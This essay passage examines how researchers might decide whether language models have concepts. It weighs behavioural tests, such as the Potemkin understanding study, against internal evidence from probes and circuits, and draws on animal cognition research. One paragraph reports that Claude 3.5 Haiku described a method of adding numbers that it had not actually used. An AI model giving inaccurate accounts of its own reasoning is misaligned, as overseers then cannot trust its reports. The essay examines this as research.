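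Pronouns suit the look-alike test well. Consider "She swapped the lemon for a plum because it was too sour" and "She swapped the lemon for a plum because it was sweeter". Both sentences mention both fruits, but "it" refers to the lemon in the first and the plum in the second. Like the patch that sends 80 units of light, the word is ambiguous without its context. The researcher could check whether the model's state at "it" changes between the sentences. Many language models process text strictly from left to right, so for them she would have to put the deciding words before "it" or read the state at the end of the sentence.

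The comparison is also weaker for names. Light and surface combine by a fixed rule, which is why DeepCC could handle lights it had never seen. Names are set by convention, and no rule would let a reader work out that *citron* means lemon, so a stable response to several names may come from a memorised list. Descriptions are closer to the visual case because a writer can compose a new one from familiar words. If a lemon feature responds to a description that nobody had written before, that is more like adjusting for a new light.

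In text, conditions are also harder to vary without changing the thing described. A photographer can change the lighting without changing the lemon, but a writer who changes the sentence around "lemon" usually changes what it says about the lemon. If a feature is less active in a recipe than in a poem, it may be wrongly sensitive to style, or it may be responding correctly to the lemon being an ingredient in the recipe and a metaphor in the poem.

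Perceptual states and concepts differ most when the thing they represent is absent. A perceptual state for lemons ought to be inactive in a kitchen without lemons, and if it is active, it is wrong. But a thinker needs the concept LEMON to understand "There are no lemons in the kitchen". A feature that is equally active for this sentence and for "There are lemons in the kitchen" would fail as a lemon detector, but it would behave as a reusable part of both thoughts should. The researcher therefore has to decide whether she is looking for a perceptual state or a concept before she runs any of the tests on text.

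## What to conclude when behaviour and internal evidence disagree

Evidence from inside a network can conflict with evidence from its behaviour in two ways. A researcher might find a state that responds to lemons in every language and picture she tries, but the model keeps giving silly answers about lemons. Or a model might answer every question about lemons correctly, but she can find no single state on which those answers depend. If she trusts behaviour, she will conclude that only the second model has the concept LEMON, whereas if she trusts internal states, she may conclude that only the first does.

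### Right definitions and wrong examples

A model can explain a concept correctly and still behave erratically when using it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* with 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then asked it to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting.

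The models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They were wrong on about 28% of the classification tasks, which is reported as 0.55 because the researchers doubled the errors so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

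Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They explain why potemkins matter by looking at how exams work. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if the correct interpretation is the only one a human might hold that gives the right answer to all of them. Short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a question or two will reveal it. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no human does, it can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

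The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. He or she also complains about the doubling, but the post's corrected table halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, though they selected these to make the point.

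The results by subject raise a further doubt. Averaging the published rates over the seven models, and undoing the doubling, gives the following.

| Subject | Wrong classifications | Failed generation | Failed editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at classifying biases and best at generating them, and the reverse holds for game theory. The tasks probably explain much of this. Psychologists labelled the biases by reading Reddit posts and voting, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The game theory prompts added requirements, such as a payoff table in which no number appears twice. Taken literally, this is impossible for symmetric games, because two players who choose the same action receive the same payoff. That affects one concept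 out of nine, but other prompts also required much besides the concept.

GPT-4o's trouble with rhyme is harder to explain away. Anyone who can apply a definition can use it to recognise instances, so defining and classifying ought to agree. When they don't, the classifications should usually count for more. Suppose a model that has a concept defines it correctly 98% of the time, and a model that lacks it does so 90% of the time by repeating a textbook. The likelihood ratio for a correct definition is then 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.1, which is very weak evidence. If the first model gets a classification question right 90% of the time and the second gets it right half the time, the ratio for a correct answer is 1.8, and a researcher can ask many such questions.

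Mancoridis and colleagues added correct classifications to the keystone and found that this only modestly improved the chance that a model would answer ten further questions correctly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

### Later evidence

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, points out that by May 2026 researchers had access to models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which can reason at length and use tools. It adds that a result isn't false just because it came from an older model. Still, the 2025 failure rates can't be assumed to apply to the best models of late 2026.

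Similar gaps appear in newer studies of smaller models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what a character believed or felt in 99.4% of cases, but predicted the character's resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. The experiments covered three open models with at most about 20 billion parameters. Reminding a model of the character's mental state, or asking it to take the character's perspective, could recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining. This suggests that the errors came partly from failing to apply knowledge the models already had.

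Models' grasp of definitions can also be weaker than the 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models notice when a term appears in the wrong context, but often accept incomplete definitions and reject correct ones. A model that produces a good definition may therefore be unable to tell it from a slightly flawed version.

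### A good map and a lost taxi

The Potemkin study measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether GPT-4o had a sound internal state for rhyme that failed to control what it wrote. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is a real possibility. They describe language models as "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and jointly produce each word. A sound mechanism might be inactive, misapplied or outweighed by worse ones, and the resulting mistakes could look the same in the model's behaviour.

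Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It nearly always proposed legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to make detours. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the city's street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the same model's activations and found a faithful map of Manhattan. They traced the errors to the mechanism that marks the taxi's position on this map. On unfamiliar kinds of trip, it marked the position too weakly, and a wrong intersection could become active instead.

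Queloz and Beckmann also cite work by Rai and colleagues on models that failed to balance parentheses. Strengthening the models' more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. This is stronger evidence than a decoded map alone, because the intervention produced the missing behaviour. A researcher who finds a clean lemon feature in a model that gives nonsensical answers about lemons could try the same thing. If strengthening the feature improves the answers, the model had information about lemons that it wasn't using properly. If it doesn't, the feature may track something else, or lack the causal role that many philosophers require of a representation.

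Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the relevant circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry governs the output. The distinction is useful, but it makes it easy to excuse any failure by supposing that good circuitry is hidden somewhere. Someone who says that a model has the concept LEMON despite its behaviour should therefore be able to point to the circuitry.

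### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that present methods for looking inside models are too fragile to support claims about mental states. They discuss beliefs, desires and intentions, not concepts. They say researchers usually list the features a belief should have, find a candidate state inside the model, and check it against the list. One list requires the states to be accurate, fit together, occur across many topics, and guide the model's output.

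Some of the fragility is technical. A probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true was trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Later researchers overcame many such problems, but one group found two directions where others had looked for one: a general direction for truth, and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Results also vary with the labels researchers choose. In a model trained on Othello, probing for "mine" and "yours" gives very different results from probing for "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe meant to detect "true" may have found "widely believed by experts" instead.

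Their main objection would remain even if the probes worked better. A lawyer may take it for granted in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Like a belief, it guides what she does and has to fit with other things she takes for granted, so it could meet most of the conditions on the list. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what she does. Training a probe on a fixed set of labelled sentences doesn't involve this comparison.

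Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe a model's behaviour first, while varying its instructions, tools, the wording of requests and the length of the conversation. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model without the capacity would almost certainly fail. In one study they praise, models stated a view on single-use plastics, read or debated about the subject, then stated their view again and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted.

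The point about labels also applies to concepts. An internal state doesn't come labelled LEMON or CITRUS, and how the model treats limes is a good reason to prefer one label to the other. But the rest of the argument counts against narrow experiments more than against internal ones. Researchers discovered the truth classifier's failure with negation by testing it on a wider range of sentences. They could also vary the stakes and the evidence while recording activations. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a place, though they don't think these methods make up even the largest part of the account.

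### What behaviour leaves open

Conversely, a model can behave well for the wrong reasons. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) recall Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by finding each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. It is a conversational version of LOOK-UP, the table of falling times. Real language models differ from this machine because they have limited room for memorised text and produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. But they might still succeed only on questions that closely resemble ones they have seen. Beckmann and Queloz reserve their highest tier of understanding for models that find a procedure that works for a whole class of inputs.

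Careful experiments can make memorisation less plausible without examining the model's internals. Millière and Buckner describe models whose training text always put the subject next to its verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them, which shows that the ability extends to new cases. In another study, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and its verb agreement got worse, which shows that the model depends on that information.

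Queloz and Beckmann give a practical reason for wanting both kinds of evidence. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis and then proposes a surprising diagnosis for an unusual patient. The doctor would like to know how well the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she asked the model to find out. Queloz and Beckmann also describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, partly by the actors' names. Replacing an actor's name often reversed the classification. This behavioural test could have exposed the shortcut, but only to someone who already suspected that the names mattered.

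### Good answers without a single state

In the second conflict, a model answers well but researchers find no single state behind its answers. Queloz and Beckmann think it is a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't understand. They call this mistake the localisation fallacy. A researcher finds that a sound circuit produces the right answers in some cases but is inactive in others, and infers that nothing sound produces the answers in those other cases. A different sound circuit may be producing them.

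*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could sustain a task when all the others were masked. It repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections, and across twenty searches it found several sets with little overlap. This undermines the assumption that the network has only one circuit for each task. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses all of these circuits, because a search through so many connections may assemble a set that works alone but contributes little when nothing is masked.

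Relying on a crude heuristic isn't enough reason to dismiss a model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, it makes a rough estimate that contributes to the correct sum. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used.

A single mechanism gives better reason to expect success on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers and to work out which month comes eight months after June. It converts the months to numbers, gets 14, and later converts 14 to February. This gives a reason to expect sensible answers about weekdays too. If separate mechanisms handled numbers and months, success with one would be little reason to expect success with the other. The lack of a single lemon state wouldn't show that a model lacks LEMON, but a researcher would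 have to test naming, explaining and reasoning about lemons separately.

### Asking for both

To decide whether language models have beliefs and desires, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether the models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from rival theories. A state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have acquired its role through some process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five, at least to some degree.

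Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence settles whether the models' output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its move. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases representations may be present but very complex and dependent on context.

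On this approach, neither of our two models would clearly have beliefs about lemons. The one with the clean feature and silly answers has the representation but lacks the dispositions, while the other may have only the dispositions. But having a concept may require less than having a belief, since a person can have the concept UNICORN and believe nothing about any actual unicorn. Goldstein and Levinstein's division is therefore more useful for reporting what a model lacks than for testing whether it has LEMON.

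### Monkeys, ants and dead infants

People who study animals met this problem first. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid, which corpses give off as they decay. They will also carry out a live, struggling ant if an experimenter has daubed it with the acid. The ants normally sort the dead from the living very well, but few of us would say they have the concept DEATH.

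Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), argued that an animal with a concept of death would need a representation that isn't tied to any one cue, so that unrelated cues could lead it to the same conclusion. They proposed an experiment with vervet monkey mothers, who respond to recordings of their own infants' calls. After an infant died, researchers would play its recorded call to the mother. The recording is the same, so if she responds differently from before, the sound can't be the reason. Researchers would also need to test mothers whose infants were alive but elsewhere, because a mother might respond differently to any call from an absent infant.

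For a network, the equivalent is a familiar cue in a situation where the usual response is no longer right. A researcher could give a model a story in which someone squeezes the only lemon in the house, throws away the peel, and later reaches into the fruit bowl "for the lemon". If the model responds only to the word, it will continue as if the lemon were there, but if it keeps track of the lemon, it will predict an empty bowl. To meet the requirement for unrelated cues, the researcher could describe what happened to the lemon in French in one version and show a photograph of the squeezed peel in another.

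In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen added a requirement about mistakes. He proposed that we have good reason to credit an animal with a concept of X if it systematically tells some Xs from non-Xs, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and can learn to do better as a result. The ant with the live nestmate meets only the first condition.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to the second. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A model with a consistent misconception would never contradict itself, so a low rate doesn't show that a model can detect its errors. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself less than 5% of the time on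 this test, but when it had to write questions, answer them and then grade its answers, its grades were wrong 43% of the time.

A better test would start from known mistakes. Suppose a model misidentifies 20 fruits out of 100, and the researcher asks it to review all its answers without telling it which are wrong. If it withdraws 15 of the 20 wrong answers (75%) and 8 of the 80 right ones (10%), it can evidently tell them apart. A model that merely doubts any answer when questioned would withdraw both at the same rate. Allen's last condition also requires the model to become more accurate on new fruit afterwards. A model whose weights no longer change could meet this condition only within a conversation, unless its developers used the corrections for further training.

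### Unlike any animal

Tests designed for animals may not transfer to networks. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk posted on Cambridge Open Engage in January 2026, argues that today's models succeed and fail in patterns found in no natural intelligence. According to its abstract, these patterns draw attention to aspects of human thought that earlier work mostly overlooked and that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

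It doesn't name those aspects, but the rhyme example suggests one. People who can explain a rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme can usually write a rhyming couplet. These abilities occur together so regularly in people that we seldom ask whether having the concept requires all of them. If it does, GPT-4o lacked the concept of an ABAB poem, whatever researchers might have found inside it. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the connection between explaining and doing is a fact about people, which we shouldn't build into our idea of what a machine understands. Their view is useful in practice because it lets us tell a poet that she can ask GPT-4o to check her rhymes but shouldn't ask it to write them. It also means that the claim "the model has the concept" is incomplete until someone says for which tasks.
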